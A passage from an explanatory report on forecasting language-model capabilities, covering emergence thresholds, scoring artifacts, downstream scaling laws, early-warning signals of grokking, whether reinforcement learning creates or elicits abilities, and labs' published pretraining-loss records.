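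Zhao and colleagues did find a real threshold at three layers, where highly successful networks suddenly appeared, although most networks of that size still failed. The smallest network that can learn a skill may thus be much smaller than the networks that usually learn it. The split between successful and failed networks remained when the researchers replaced all-or-nothing scoring with a continuous measure of error, so the scoring did not create it.

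Retraining a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much. Zhao and colleagues instead took models from Qwen2.5, an open model family, randomized the weights in the last attention layer and the output layer, and continued training with 80 different seeds. A tenth of the new training data came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The models with half a billion weights split into one group that scored near zero and another that scored 25% or more. Models three times as large all scored around 25% or better. Since guessing among four answers gives 25%, the groups differed mostly in whether the models had learned to answer in the right format. Randomizing two layers is also a poor substitute for repeating all of pretraining.

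In a third experiment, the researchers trained small models from scratch to turn statements into questions. Three-layer networks mostly scored around 70%. Most six-layer networks scored 100% because they had learned the grammatical rule, but some scored zero because they consistently applied a wrong rule based on word order. The larger networks followed a rule more consistently, but the random seed still determined which rule they learned.

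Even a forecaster who understood the effects of scale perfectly might therefore be able to give only a probability. A developer who can afford only one large run gets a single draw from the distribution of possible outcomes, and may never find out whether another run would have gone differently.

### Warning signs

If an ability builds up before it shows in a score, some other measurement might reveal it earlier. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained a model with 3.6 million weights to write Shakespeare one character at a time. They tracked the length of its words and how many were real. Early in training, they found that several of these statistics shifted together as fragments turned into words, while the loss curves showed nothing unusual.

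Hong and Hong call this a phase transition, by analogy with melting ice. Zhao, whose definition of mechanistic emergence requires a change inside the model, argues that a steep curve is not enough to call something a phase transition. Researchers should also identify a quantity that reflects the mechanism and changes more sharply as the model or its training grows. Word statistics come from the model's output, so they can show that its writing changed quickly but not what changed inside it.

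In 2026 several groups tested internal measurements as warnings of grokking. *ILDR* (2026) points out that the overall size of the weights, an obvious candidate, usually changes too late, during grokking or after it. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) reports better results with spectral entropy, roughly a measure of how many independent directions a network is using. Spectral entropy explained about half of the variation in the time left before grokking, and gave useful predictions about 12,000 steps ahead on average. To check for false alarms, *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) includes networks that never grok. The test was very small, with five networks that grokked and twelve that did not, and some of the twelve still gave high readings.

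In *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, Xu (2026) used a signal that requires no knowledge of the mechanism. Xu updated a network on one batch of training examples and then another, then returned to the starting point and used the same batches in reverse order. The two sets of final weights differ little when training is proceeding smoothly, and a growing difference indicates that something is changing. In two small language-like tasks, turning commands into actions and counting nested brackets, the difference rose before the jump in performance in all 26 runs where Xu could compare their timing. Amplifying the effect brought the jump forward by about a third in one task and a half in the other, while suppressing the related weight changes delayed or prevented it. This is the best evidence that researchers can detect hidden progress without first understanding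 it. However, the signal doesn't identify which ability is about to appear. Xu knew which one to expect because each network had only one thing to learn.

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026), the most careful forecasting test so far, used the early-layer head that records the previous token to predict when the induction head would form. In 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in their seeds, the ability to copy repeated sequences appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. Aoyama and colleagues' formula would predict the same step for all 30, whereas the early head gave a separate prediction for each network, typically 975 steps ahead, or about 15% of the training. A rule based on the loss predicted the order in which the networks gained the ability just as well, but only about 50 steps ahead.

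Howe then fixed the forecasting rule before testing it on 20 new networks, half with a different design and half with a different artificial language. The forecasts were right for 19 of them. The rule failed when the speed of training changed, because the gap between the early head appearing and copying more than doubled. A proportional rule worked better. It puts the start of copying at about 1.19 times the step at which the early head appears, so if the head appears at step 5,000, copying should follow at around step 5,950. This rule was right for all five networks in a further test.

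False alarms were harder to avoid. Howe built networks that could not learn to copy, either because they had only one layer or because their training text never repeated itself. The early head never formed in these networks when they were trained on a simple language. But when the language made knowing the previous token useful for reasons other than copying, the head formed in all ten networks, causing a false alarm each time. Howe removed the false alarms by also requiring an early improvement in copying, which is possible only if one knows what behavior to look for.

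Howe also tried a more general probe that needed no such knowledge. It seemed to warn of grokking 34,200 steps ahead, but it failed on new networks. There it raised false alarms and responded largely to the experimenter's changes to training. Xu's signal did better, but it was tested on small networks with a single task.

### How far the results reach

These forecasts fall far short of forecasting AGI. Howe notes that most abilities of concern have no known precursor, and that the largest developers train each model only once, with no comparison runs in which the ability is blocked. A developer could in principle do such runs at any scale, but they would add to the cost of training.

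Sudden changes do occur inside networks, and researchers have analyzed them in detail. Every case they understand well is narrow: adding numbers that wrap around like hours on a clock, repeating a sequence, or applying a simple task from the examples to the next question. The broadest of these mechanisms exist in models with fewer than a hundred million weights. None of the experiments has shown a single mechanism that appears only in larger models and improves many unrelated abilities at once.

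## Do benchmark scores really jump as models grow?

The idea that language models gain abilities suddenly as they grow comes mainly from benchmarks, standard sets of questions researchers use to compare models. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) gathered dozens of abilities from earlier research that larger models had and smaller ones lacked, and called them emergent. On a graph of scores against computing power, the scores for such an ability stay at the level of guessing, then rise steeply. Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could have predicted the rise by extending the line from the smaller models.

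### The curves of 2022

Their main examples were eight tasks and five families of models: OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. One task tested three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. The smaller GPT-3 models scored close to zero, but scores rose sharply at 13 billion weights, a size that took about 2 × 10²² arithmetic operations to train. For LaMDA, the rise came at 68 billion weights and about 10²³ operations. On the MMLU exam, which covers 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion weights or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

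Wei and colleagues also sorted the 210 tasks of BIG-Bench by hand. They listed 58 on which scores improved smoothly with model size and 25 on which scores had jumped with GPT-3 or LaMDA. On some other tasks, scores jumped only with PaLM, and on some, no model beat guessing. They found no clear pattern in where the jumps occurred. Scores often jumped on tasks involving analogies or emotional understanding, but did so less often on arithmetic tasks than the researchers had expected.

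The curves had very few points. DeepMind's Gopher family, for example, had a model with 7 billion weights and one with 280 billion, with none in between, and the larger one used about 43 times as much computation. A score that rose steadily across that gap would look the same as one that jumped.

Scores also depended on more than model size. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion weights beat chance, while GPT-3, with 175 billion, and LaMDA, with 137 billion, did not. Wei and colleagues suggested that PaLM had better training data or a better design, but they could not check because retraining the models with one difference at a time would have cost too much.

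### All-or-nothing scoring

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. When they replotted the results with continuous measures, they found mostly smooth improvement across model families, according to Hong and Hong.

The arithmetic is the same as for a ten-step job in which every step must go right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and its mistakes are independent, the formula for an answer of ℓ tokens is

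score ≈ p^ℓ = e^(−ℓL)

where L is the loss per token. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024) give an equivalent version in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*. The table applies the formula to five imaginary models, from smallest to largest.

| Chance of getting each token right | Loss per token | Score on two-token answers | Score on ten-token answers |
|---|---|---|---|
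| 50% | 0.69 | 25% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 0.22 | 64% | 11% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 81% | 35% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 90% | 60% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 98% | 90% |

On two-token answers, even the smallest model gets a quarter of the questions right, and larger models do steadily better. On ten-token answers, the smallest model would most likely get none of 100 questions right, so it would seem to lack the ability. Real mistakes are not independent, since one wrong digit often leads to another, but the effect does not depend on the exact numbers.

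Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo claimed that the improvement becomes more predictable under a continuous measure, so it no longer meets a definition of emergence based on surprise. They allowed that some real discontinuities might exist. As Havlík points out, they did not tell researchers to stop using all-or-nothing scores.

Users usually need the whole answer to be right. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and a program with one wrong line may not run. A model that improves steadily can therefore become useful quite suddenly. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if it jumps under one measure and rises smoothly under another. The jump matters to a customer deciding whether to buy the model, but it is not evidence that a new mechanism has appeared in the weights, because steady progress on each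 token would produce the same jump.

### Jumps that survive better scoring

Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation and found it incomplete. On six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the correct answers fell even among small models whose scores had not risen, as the scoring argument would predict. But on three tasks with written answers, scores that gave partial credit also jumped. Other emergent tasks were multiple-choice, so small mistakes could not add up over a long answer.

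In the most detailed reply, *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues compared models by loss instead of size, because a small model trained on a lot of text can match a larger one trained on less. They trained three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights, on up to 3 trillion tokens, and tested copies saved about every 43 billion tokens. They also trained 28 smaller models from scratch, and used the same mixture of English and Chinese text for all the models.

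At the same loss, models of different sizes scored about the same on all 12 tests. On eight of the tests, scores rose from the start as loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then climbed gradually. These four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of a set of math word problems.

Du and colleagues then rescored the two exams with two continuous measures. The first, the probability that the model gave to the right option, also stayed flat until the loss fell to about 2.2. The second, the Brier score, adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the correct answer, so lower is better. It improved before the threshold, but Du and colleagues argued that this improvement did not show that the model had learned to answer the questions. With four options, a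 model that is always certain of option A has an average Brier score of 1.5, and a model that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75, although neither has learned anything about the questions. In their experiment, the score fell below 0.75 only after the threshold.

Exams and word problems share a threshold, as one would expect if a single new mechanism helped with both. The multiple-choice format alone cannot explain the threshold, because scores on RACE, a reading test in a similar format, rose from the start. Du and colleagues thought the four tests showed a delay because they were harder. They did not rescore the word problems with a continuous measure, so all-or-nothing scoring could still explain the delay there. They also did not look for a mechanism inside the models.

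The threshold would be useful for forecasting if researchers knew it in advance. Suppose that an ability appears once the loss falls below η, and that with a fixed amount of training text the loss depends on the number of weights N as

L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α

where L∞ is the loss that would remain at any size, and N₀ and α are constants that researchers fit to past models. Solving for N gives the size at which the ability should appear:

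N = N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

Everything on the right except η can come from small models. Du and colleagues learned η only by training models that passed it. They warned that η depends on the training text and how the developer splits it into tokens, and that larger models may not reveal any new thresholds.

The number of layers in a network can also set a hard limit on what it can do. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer can solve at a given difficulty only if it has enough layers. Changing the scoring would not remove that threshold. The result shows that smaller models can truly lack an ability, but it concerns one artificial task, and nobody has shown that the jumps in Wei and colleagues' collection have the same cause.

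### Why single tests are hard to predict

Even a smooth measure can be hard to predict. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) studied how multiple-choice scores lose their connection with model scale. They tested five families of openly available models, the largest with 13 billion weights, on twelve benchmarks.

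Scoring a multiple-choice question takes three steps. First, the model assigns a probability to everything it might write next, including the right answer. The scorer then keeps only the listed options and rescales their probabilities to add up to 100%. Finally, the model gets a point if the right option has the highest probability.

For each question, Schaeffer and colleagues measured how closely the result of each scoring step followed the computing power used in training. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the logarithm of the first probability had a correlation above 0.75 with computing power for about 90% of questions. After the scorer discarded everything but the answer options, only 40% of questions had a correlation that high. Turning the probabilities into right or wrong answers weakened the correlation further. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

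Multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast because they also depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options. Suppose a question asks for the capital of Australia, and a small model gives "Canberra" a probability of 2% and "Sydney" 1%, with the rest spread over words that are not among the options. A larger model has learned that the answer must be an Australian city, and gives "Canberra" 10% and "Sydney" 15%. The probability of the right answer has risen fivefold, but the larger model chooses "Sydney" and gets the question wrong. To forecast the score, a researcher would have to predict the probability of each wrong option as well, question by question.

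Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities models assign to right and wrong options tend to rise together, so it may be possible to predict both. But among questions with the same probability on the right answer, the probability on the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. This variation doesn't cancel out over many questions, because moving probability from one wrong option to another affects the score only if one of them is close to overtaking the right answer.

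The Brier score did not solve the problem, since it also depends on the probabilities a model assigns to the wrong options. This limits how much the earlier argument about scoring helps a forecaster, because a continuous measure may remove the appearance of a jump without necessarily making the next model's score predictable.

### What small models can predict

Forecasts work much better for averages over many tests. Gadre and colleagues trained 104 models with between 11 million and 6.9 billion weights on three collections of web text. They first predicted a large model's loss from its size and amount of training text, then used the loss to predict its average error rate:

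Err(L) = ε − k·e^(−γL)

Here ε is roughly the error rate of a model that guesses, and k and γ are constants that set how quickly the error rate drops as loss falls. They fitted this formula using six models, which together took about a twentieth of the computation needed to train the 6.9-billion-weight model whose error rate they wanted to predict.

The predicted error rate averaged over 17 tests was off by 0.05% to 3%, depending on which of three collections of text the models were trained on. Predictions for individual tests could be far less accurate. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage, they were off by 26% for one collection and about 80% for the other two. If the true error rate were 30%, a prediction that was off by 80% would miss by 24 percentage points.

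Gadre and colleagues predicted MMLU scores with errors of less than 3%, but this may not mean much. They trained their models on only 138 billion tokens, and Du and colleagues' models with 6 billion weights still did little better than guessing on MMLU after 250 billion. The predictions were probably accurate because Gadre and colleagues expected scores to stay near the level of guessing.

The accuracy of the forecasts for averages also depended on the choice of tests and models. Gadre and colleagues picked the 17 tests because even a model with 154 million weights beat chance on them by at least ten points. On the full set of 46 tests, the errors were between 0.8% and 2.8%. When they left out the largest of the six models used for fitting, which had 1.4 billion weights, the error in their best forecast rose from 0.05% to more than 10%.

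An average can also hide a new ability. If a model's score on one of 46 tests went from 0% to 100%, the average would rise by about 2 percentage points, which is close to the size of the larger errors in these forecasts.

Researchers at Apple later had more success with individual tests. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skipped the loss and predicted scores directly from computing power. Their law is

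−ln Q = A/C^α

where Q is the share of correct answers, C is the amount of computation, and A and α are constants for each test. For multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled the scores so that guessing counts as zero.

This law is smooth, but it can produce a curve that looks like emergence. Suppose α is 0.3, so ten times the computation halves −ln Q. If a model scores 0.25%, successive tenfold increases in computation would raise the score to about 5%, 22%, 47%, 69% and 83%. Someone who saw only the first three scores might think an ability had appeared from nowhere, even though the same formula produced all six.

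Krajewski and colleagues ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion weights. They fitted the law to training runs of 3 × 10¹⁸ to 6 × 10²¹ operations, then predicted scores on 12 benchmarks for models trained with up to 6.7 times more computation. The predictions missed by 2 percentage points on average. The error was 0.5 points on SciQ, a set of science questions, but 5.6 points on the math word problems that Du and colleagues had used. Methods that predict the loss first and then the score, as Gadre and colleagues' did, had relative errors more than three times as large. Krajewski and colleagues attributed this to mistakes in the first step carrying over into the second.

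According to Krajewski and colleagues, OpenAI had made a longer extrapolation for GPT-4, predicting its average success on a set of programming problems from models trained with a thousandth of the computation. Results on individual problems did not always improve with scale, even though the average did.

Apple's law gives reliable forecasts only once models have started to succeed at a test. Krajewski and colleagues fitted it only to scores at least five points above guessing, because lower scores were too noisy, and they found that the amount of computation needed before forecasts become reliable differs from test to test. The training text also affects scores. When they trained models on ordinary web text alone, without the added code and mathematics, scores on programming and math tests stayed at the level of guessing. They tested only pretrained models, and noted that later stages of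 training can change the scores.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), however, reexamined results from earlier studies, including those of Gadre and colleagues, and found that most individual tasks did not follow a predictable law. Some scores fell as models improved, some showed no trend and some jumped. Changing the training text, or the text used to measure the loss, could also change the pattern. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports a count by Lourie and colleagues in which as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably.

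These findings conflict less than they seem to. Apple's team used one training recipe, chose popular benchmarks and left out scores near chance, which all make a regular curve more likely. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* used data from projects with different set-ups, and says that better methods may overcome some of the difficulties. *Small-Scale Experiments* also reports that loss and ability correspond closely as long as the training data stay the same, even when the model's size or design changes. That relationship becomes less regular when a developer improves the data for each new model.

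### Looking ahead from below the threshold

Scores are hardest to predict on a test where every existing model is still guessing. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) offers a partial solution, which is to finetune existing models, or train them further, on examples of the task. Finetuned models start to improve at a smaller size, and researchers can use this shift to estimate how large a model must be to start succeeding without finetuning. The method accurately predicted that point for models trained with up to four times as much computation as those used to make the prediction.

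A factor of four is a modest distance, since PaLM's two largest models differed by a factor of almost nine. The paper also leaves open why the method works. Finetuning might speed up a change inside the model, or it might elicit an ability the model already has. The method may work less well for tasks that combine many skills, such as the long jobs that AI agents carry out by themselves, which would seriously limit its use for forecasting AGI.

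Without a method of this kind, researchers can tell very little from a flat curve about whether the next model will succeed or every larger model will fail. One of Wei and colleagues' eight tasks, Word in Context, asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than guessing at any size. Its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be the cause, and proposed training a similar model that reads text in both directions. Chinchilla, trained with about 5 × 10²³ operations, also failed. PaLM then succeeded with 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations and without the proposed change.

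Wei and colleagues listed dozens of other tasks on which no model had yet beaten chance, and suggested that future models might suddenly succeed at some of them. Many involved abstract reasoning, such as chess and difficult mathematics. The list was a reasonable guess about where progress might come, but it gave no dates.

Researchers could at least list those tasks, because someone had written the questions. Each successful forecast started with an existing test, and with either models that could already do part of it or examples for finetuning. A new kind of general ability has no such test, so there are no earlier scores to extrapolate. An average over existing benchmarks might keep rising as predicted while the ability formed, and would reflect the ability only if it helped with tasks researchers had already included.

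## What reinforcement learning adds to a trained model

Most of the forecasts above concern pretrained models, but developers now follow pretraining with a great deal of reinforcement learning (RL). Some researchers think RL creates abilities that the pretrained (base) model did not have. Others think it elicits abilities the base model already had. For example, RL might take a base model that solves a problem once in fifty attempts and make it succeed almost every time.

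If RL only elicits abilities the model already has, a general ability must form during pretraining, so forecasters can concentrate on what larger pretraining runs will produce. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) takes this view, arguing that pretraining sets the ceiling on a model's performance. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, comes close to it in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), where he describes other methods as mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from pretraining. But if RL can create abilities, a general one could appear without any change in pretraining loss, and forecasters could not predict it from the scaling law for pretraining.

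### Why RL needs some success to start with

In a common form of RL, called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model makes several attempts at each problem. A program gives an attempt a reward r of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training software then compares each attempt with the others on the same problem:

A = (r − μ)/σ

Here μ is the average reward in the group and σ is the standard deviation. Training makes attempts with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. If two of eight attempts succeed, A is about +1.7 for each success and −0.6 for each failure. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from that problem. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, cites a proof that methods of this kind make no progress when the base model never produces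 a correct answer.

But "never" is hard to establish, because a language model gives every possible sequence of tokens some probability. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the base model has a 20% chance of getting each one right. It will get the whole solution right about once in ten million attempts. If RL raises the success rate for the whole solution to nine in ten, one researcher could say that RL created an ability, and another that it made an existing one reliable. Researchers usually avoid this dispute by setting a practical limit on the number of attempts.

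### Counting attempts

Their usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and a model's score on a benchmark is the average over all the problems. Imagine a benchmark with 100 problems. On 80 of them the base model has a 5% chance of success per attempt, and on the other 20 it has none. RL raises the 5% to 50% and makes no difference to the other 20.

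| | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 4% | 32% | 80% |
| After RL | 40% | 80% | 80% |

After RL, the model is ten times as likely to solve a problem on its first attempt, but it still cannot solve any problem that it couldn't solve before. If RL had taught it to solve any of the other 20 problems, pass@128 would have risen above 80%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared openly available models before and after RL. They tested Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion on six math benchmarks, and other models on programming and on math problems with images. The RL-trained models solved more problems when allowed one attempt at each, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. With 128 attempts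 on a benchmark called Minerva, the 32-billion-weight base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL-trained version. In one of the team's own training runs, the share of training problems the model solved in a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share it solved at least once in 256 attempts fell. RL had made the model more reliable but reduced the range of problems it could solve.

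A model given hundreds of attempts might reach some right answers by luck, so Yue and colleagues read each model's solutions to the 25 hardest school math problems it had solved. They found at least one valid solution for 24 of the base model's problems and 23 of the RL-trained model's. They also found that the base model assigned high probability to solutions written by the RL-trained model, though they checked this on only two problems.

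By contrast, distillation, which means training on solutions written by a stronger model, did enable a model to solve new problems. Later training can therefore extend a model's abilities when the new material comes from outside the model. Yue and colleagues suggested that current RL methods explore too little to do this, and left open whether much more RL would change the result.

Two later experiments support elicitation. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that fixing just the first two tokens of a base model's answer can bring its performance close to that of its RL-trained counterpart. Two tokens are too few to contain a method for solving math problems, so the base model must already have had one. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes 29 school math problems that a small model got wrong before RL and right afterwards.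 The base model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each, though these were fairly easy cases, since about a quarter of its attempts succeeded. The same paper reports that RL at first mostly taught a model to format its answers, but a further 2,000 training steps raised its accuracy from 30% to 41% even when the scoring was lenient about format.

### Problems the base model could not solve

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, suspected that popular benchmarks were obscuring new skills learned through RL. If a base model can already solve most of the problems within a few hundred attempts, RL gives it little incentive to learn anything else, and averaging results over easy and hard problems can obscure progress on the hard ones. The researchers therefore designed a task that the model could not have seen in pretraining.

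Researchers taught a Llama model with 8 billion weights 25 ways to transform a string of letters, each with a meaningless name such as "func_16". If one function reverses a string and another doubles every letter, applying them in turn to "cat" gives "ttaacc". The researchers then used RL on problems that combined two functions, and tested the model on functions they had left out of the RL training. Accuracy rose from 5% to about 30% on problems with three functions, and from 1% to 15% on problems with four. RL on single functions barely improved accuracy on these longer problems. Rejection fine-tuning, in which the model imitates its own successful attempts, also helped little, and its accuracy on problems with three functions never exceeded 2.6%.

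Arora and Goyal's theory predicts that lower pretraining loss lets a model combine more skills. Here the model learned to combine skills during RL, with no further pretraining. This ability also carried over to Countdown, a number puzzle, but only when the model already knew the basic operations.

Two other experiments began with tasks on which the base model did badly or failed completely. ProRL (2025) extended RL training well beyond the usual length. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) report in *RL Grokking Recipe* that ProRL's clearest gains came on puzzles with letter-shaped figures, where the base model had performed poorly. They note that such training used large and varied collections of problems, which makes it hard to tell why RL helped.

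Sun and colleagues experimented with problems based on Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the colored patterns on their tapes. They invented a new programming language for the game, so the pretraining text could not have contained solutions. On one family of problems, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights had a pass@128 of zero. Ordinary RL failed because there were no successes to learn from. For about 100 training steps, the researchers then gave partial credit based on how many test cases a program passed, before returning to all-or-nothing rewards. Fewer than 1% of the programs worked for about another 450 steps, and then the success rate rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

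This is good evidence that RL can take a model from practically no success to mastery. The jump happened while a single model was being trained, so it does not show that making models larger would produce such a jump. In related tests with simulations of bouncing balls, RL-trained models could handle harder problems and new combinations of familiar ones, but they usually failed when a problem required a qualitatively different approach.

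Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman found a similar limit in *Select and Improve* (2026). They taught copies of a small Qwen model to do arithmetic with relabeled numbers by working forwards through the steps, by starting at the end and undoing them, or by both strategies. After RL on longer problems, models that knew only one strategy leveled off at about 50–60% accuracy, while models that knew both reached at least 95% because RL taught them which strategy suited which problem. No model that knew only one strategy invented the other. Krishnamurthy and colleagues classify longer chains of familiar steps as an improvement to an existing strategy, whereas Yuan and colleagues count new combinations as new skills, so part of their disagreement is about what to call the same kind of progress.

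### Controlling what pretraining contained

Researchers who start from someone else's pretrained model can rarely be sure what it has already learned. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, avoided this problem by training a small transformer from scratch on an artificial language with 20 symbols. The language's rules replace short strings with single symbols, or the reverse. For example, if "ae" can become "c" and "bc" can become "a", then "bae" can become "bc" and then "a". The pretraining text contained only single steps.

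In the RL stage, the model had to reduce a long string to one symbol and was rewarded only for the right final answer. Writing out every step of the harder problems would have exceeded the 256-token limit, so the model needed shortcuts, such as going directly from "bae" to "a". On the two hardest of five levels, the pretrained model solved none of 32 problems, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After RL, the model could solve problems at these levels within 16 attempts.

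Because Abdulsalam and colleagues knew all the rules, they could check every step the model wrote. Valid shortcuts began to spread after about 5,000 rounds of RL, and by about round 12,500 they outnumbered single steps. Rejection fine-tuning improved the model faster than RL at first but then stalled. It trained the model to copy everything in a successful attempt, including invalid steps. With RL, the model also learned from failed attempts, which suppressed many of the invalid steps.

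Pretraining still determined what RL could produce. RL produced many shortcuts when the pretraining text contained long runs of shortening steps, but far fewer when the text had the same proportion of these steps and more of them were isolated. Abdulsalam and colleagues conclude that pretraining supplies the components and RL combines them into procedures. However, the hardest problems were hard only because of the token limit. With more tokens, the pretrained model might have solved some of them one step at a time, so RL may have taught it a shorter way to get answers it could already reach.

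A repeat of the experiment used a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights and problems about simplifying logic circuits. On four sets of 40 problems, each at a different level of difficulty, the RL-trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 with 16 attempts per problem. The starting model rarely solved any, even with 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained model also applied a simplification that nobody had demonstrated and that the RL problems had never required. It got this right on seven of nine circuits, though the simplification closely resembled ones it had practiced.

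A flat pass@k curve, like those Yue and colleagues found, can hide gains on some problems and losses on others. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion weights on human chess games, trained them on worked examples, and then used RL on chess puzzles. On easy puzzles, RL mostly reinforced correct moves that the model already favored. On hard ones, it sometimes promoted a correct move that the model had given a probability below 5%, but it also reinforced wrong moves. In the larger models, pass@1 rose while pass@16 barely changed.

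Shen and colleagues also found that pretraining loss predicted how well a model would do after RL. Until scores approach their ceiling, their formula is

R = R₀ + B × log₁₀(C/C₀)

where R is the share of puzzles that the model solves on its first attempt, C is the computation spent on RL, and R₀ is the score at a reference amount C₀. Each tenfold increase in RL computation adds B to the score. Models with lower pretraining loss had a higher R₀, with a rank correlation of up to 0.99, and models that had seen more pretraining text tended to have a higher B. The same pattern appeared in a math model with 1 billion weights. Even if RL creates abilities, then, pretraining loss may help to forecast the result, at least while the developer keeps the same training recipe.

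### Large gains at the same loss

Commercial models show how much a model can improve without a lower pretraining loss. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but ECI scores of 127 and 149. That 22-point gap is large compared with the gaps between some other models. GPT-4 Turbo, released 13 months after GPT-4, raised the score only from 126.2 to 127.6. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, scored 162.5, only about 13 points above o3.

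Lorica attributes much of the difference to RL, but o3 also writes out much more reasoning before it answers. OpenAI reported that while developing o3 it increased both RL computation and the amount of reasoning during use by another factor of ten. The 22-point difference reflects both RL and longer reasoning, and their effects are hard to separate because extra reasoning helps only if the model has learned to use it. Similar comparisons are harder for newer models because OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen much faster since early 2026 (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*).

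A broader estimate comes from Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, published in November 2026. It covers 19 reasoning models whose weights are publicly available, with sizes from 8 billion to 1 trillion weights and release dates from January 2025 to July 2026. Ivanov measured the loss of each base model on text written after all the models' training data ended, adjusted for their different ways of splitting text into tokens, and fitted the formula

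ECI = a + b × (loss of the base model) + c × (release date)

Ivanov estimated the constant c, the yearly improvement among models with the same loss, at 6.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period. Improvement among models with the same loss was therefore 52% as fast as improvement among the best open-weight reasoning models, with an interval of 35% to 75%. The result was about the same whether Ivanov measured loss on code, web pages or other text.

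The 52% reflects more than progress due to RL, because the release date stands in for everything that improved over time apart from the loss, including longer reasoning and distillation. Yue and colleagues found that distillation can bring in abilities from a stronger model. Ivanov also warned that the estimate may not apply to the leading closed models, especially if developers agreed to limit pretraining and put all their effort into other methods.

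Any part of these gains that comes from changed weights rather than a better harness is an internal change, but it may still be elicitation of abilities the base model already had. To test this, researchers could give the base model thousands of attempts at problems that only the RL-trained model solves. Outsiders cannot run this test on o3 because OpenAI has not released its base model. Even developers can run it only on short tasks with easily checked answers, and *Primitives and Paths* (2026) cautions that pass rates over many attempts measure a base model's abilities imperfectly. Much of the paid work in OpenAI's definition of AGI consists of projects that take weeks, for which a thousand attempts would be impractical.

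## The labs' own records of progress

For years, developers kept the pretraining loss of their strongest models secret. OpenAI published its record on 22 November 2026, and Anthropic followed on 4 December. Both did so as part of a debate about limiting the pace of AI development, but the figures are also relevant to whether pretraining still gives models new abilities.

### OpenAI's loss since GPT-3.5

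Pachocki reported how well OpenAI's base models predict a fixed set of the company's source code. OpenAI keeps this code private, so a model is unlikely to have memorized it. The developers of GPT-4.5, quoted in *GPT 4.5*, called the codebase their best text for testing models and joked that a model "is its monorepo loss", meaning its prediction error on the company's single code repository.

The table lists the loss levels Pachocki singled out and the abilities he linked to them, as given in a German account of the post, KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* ("OpenAI Wants to Measure the Pace of AI by Perplexity", 2026). Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss.

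| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Abilities that Pachocki links to this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation, the basis of the first ChatGPT |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | Useful step-by-step reasoning, the starting point for reasoning models |
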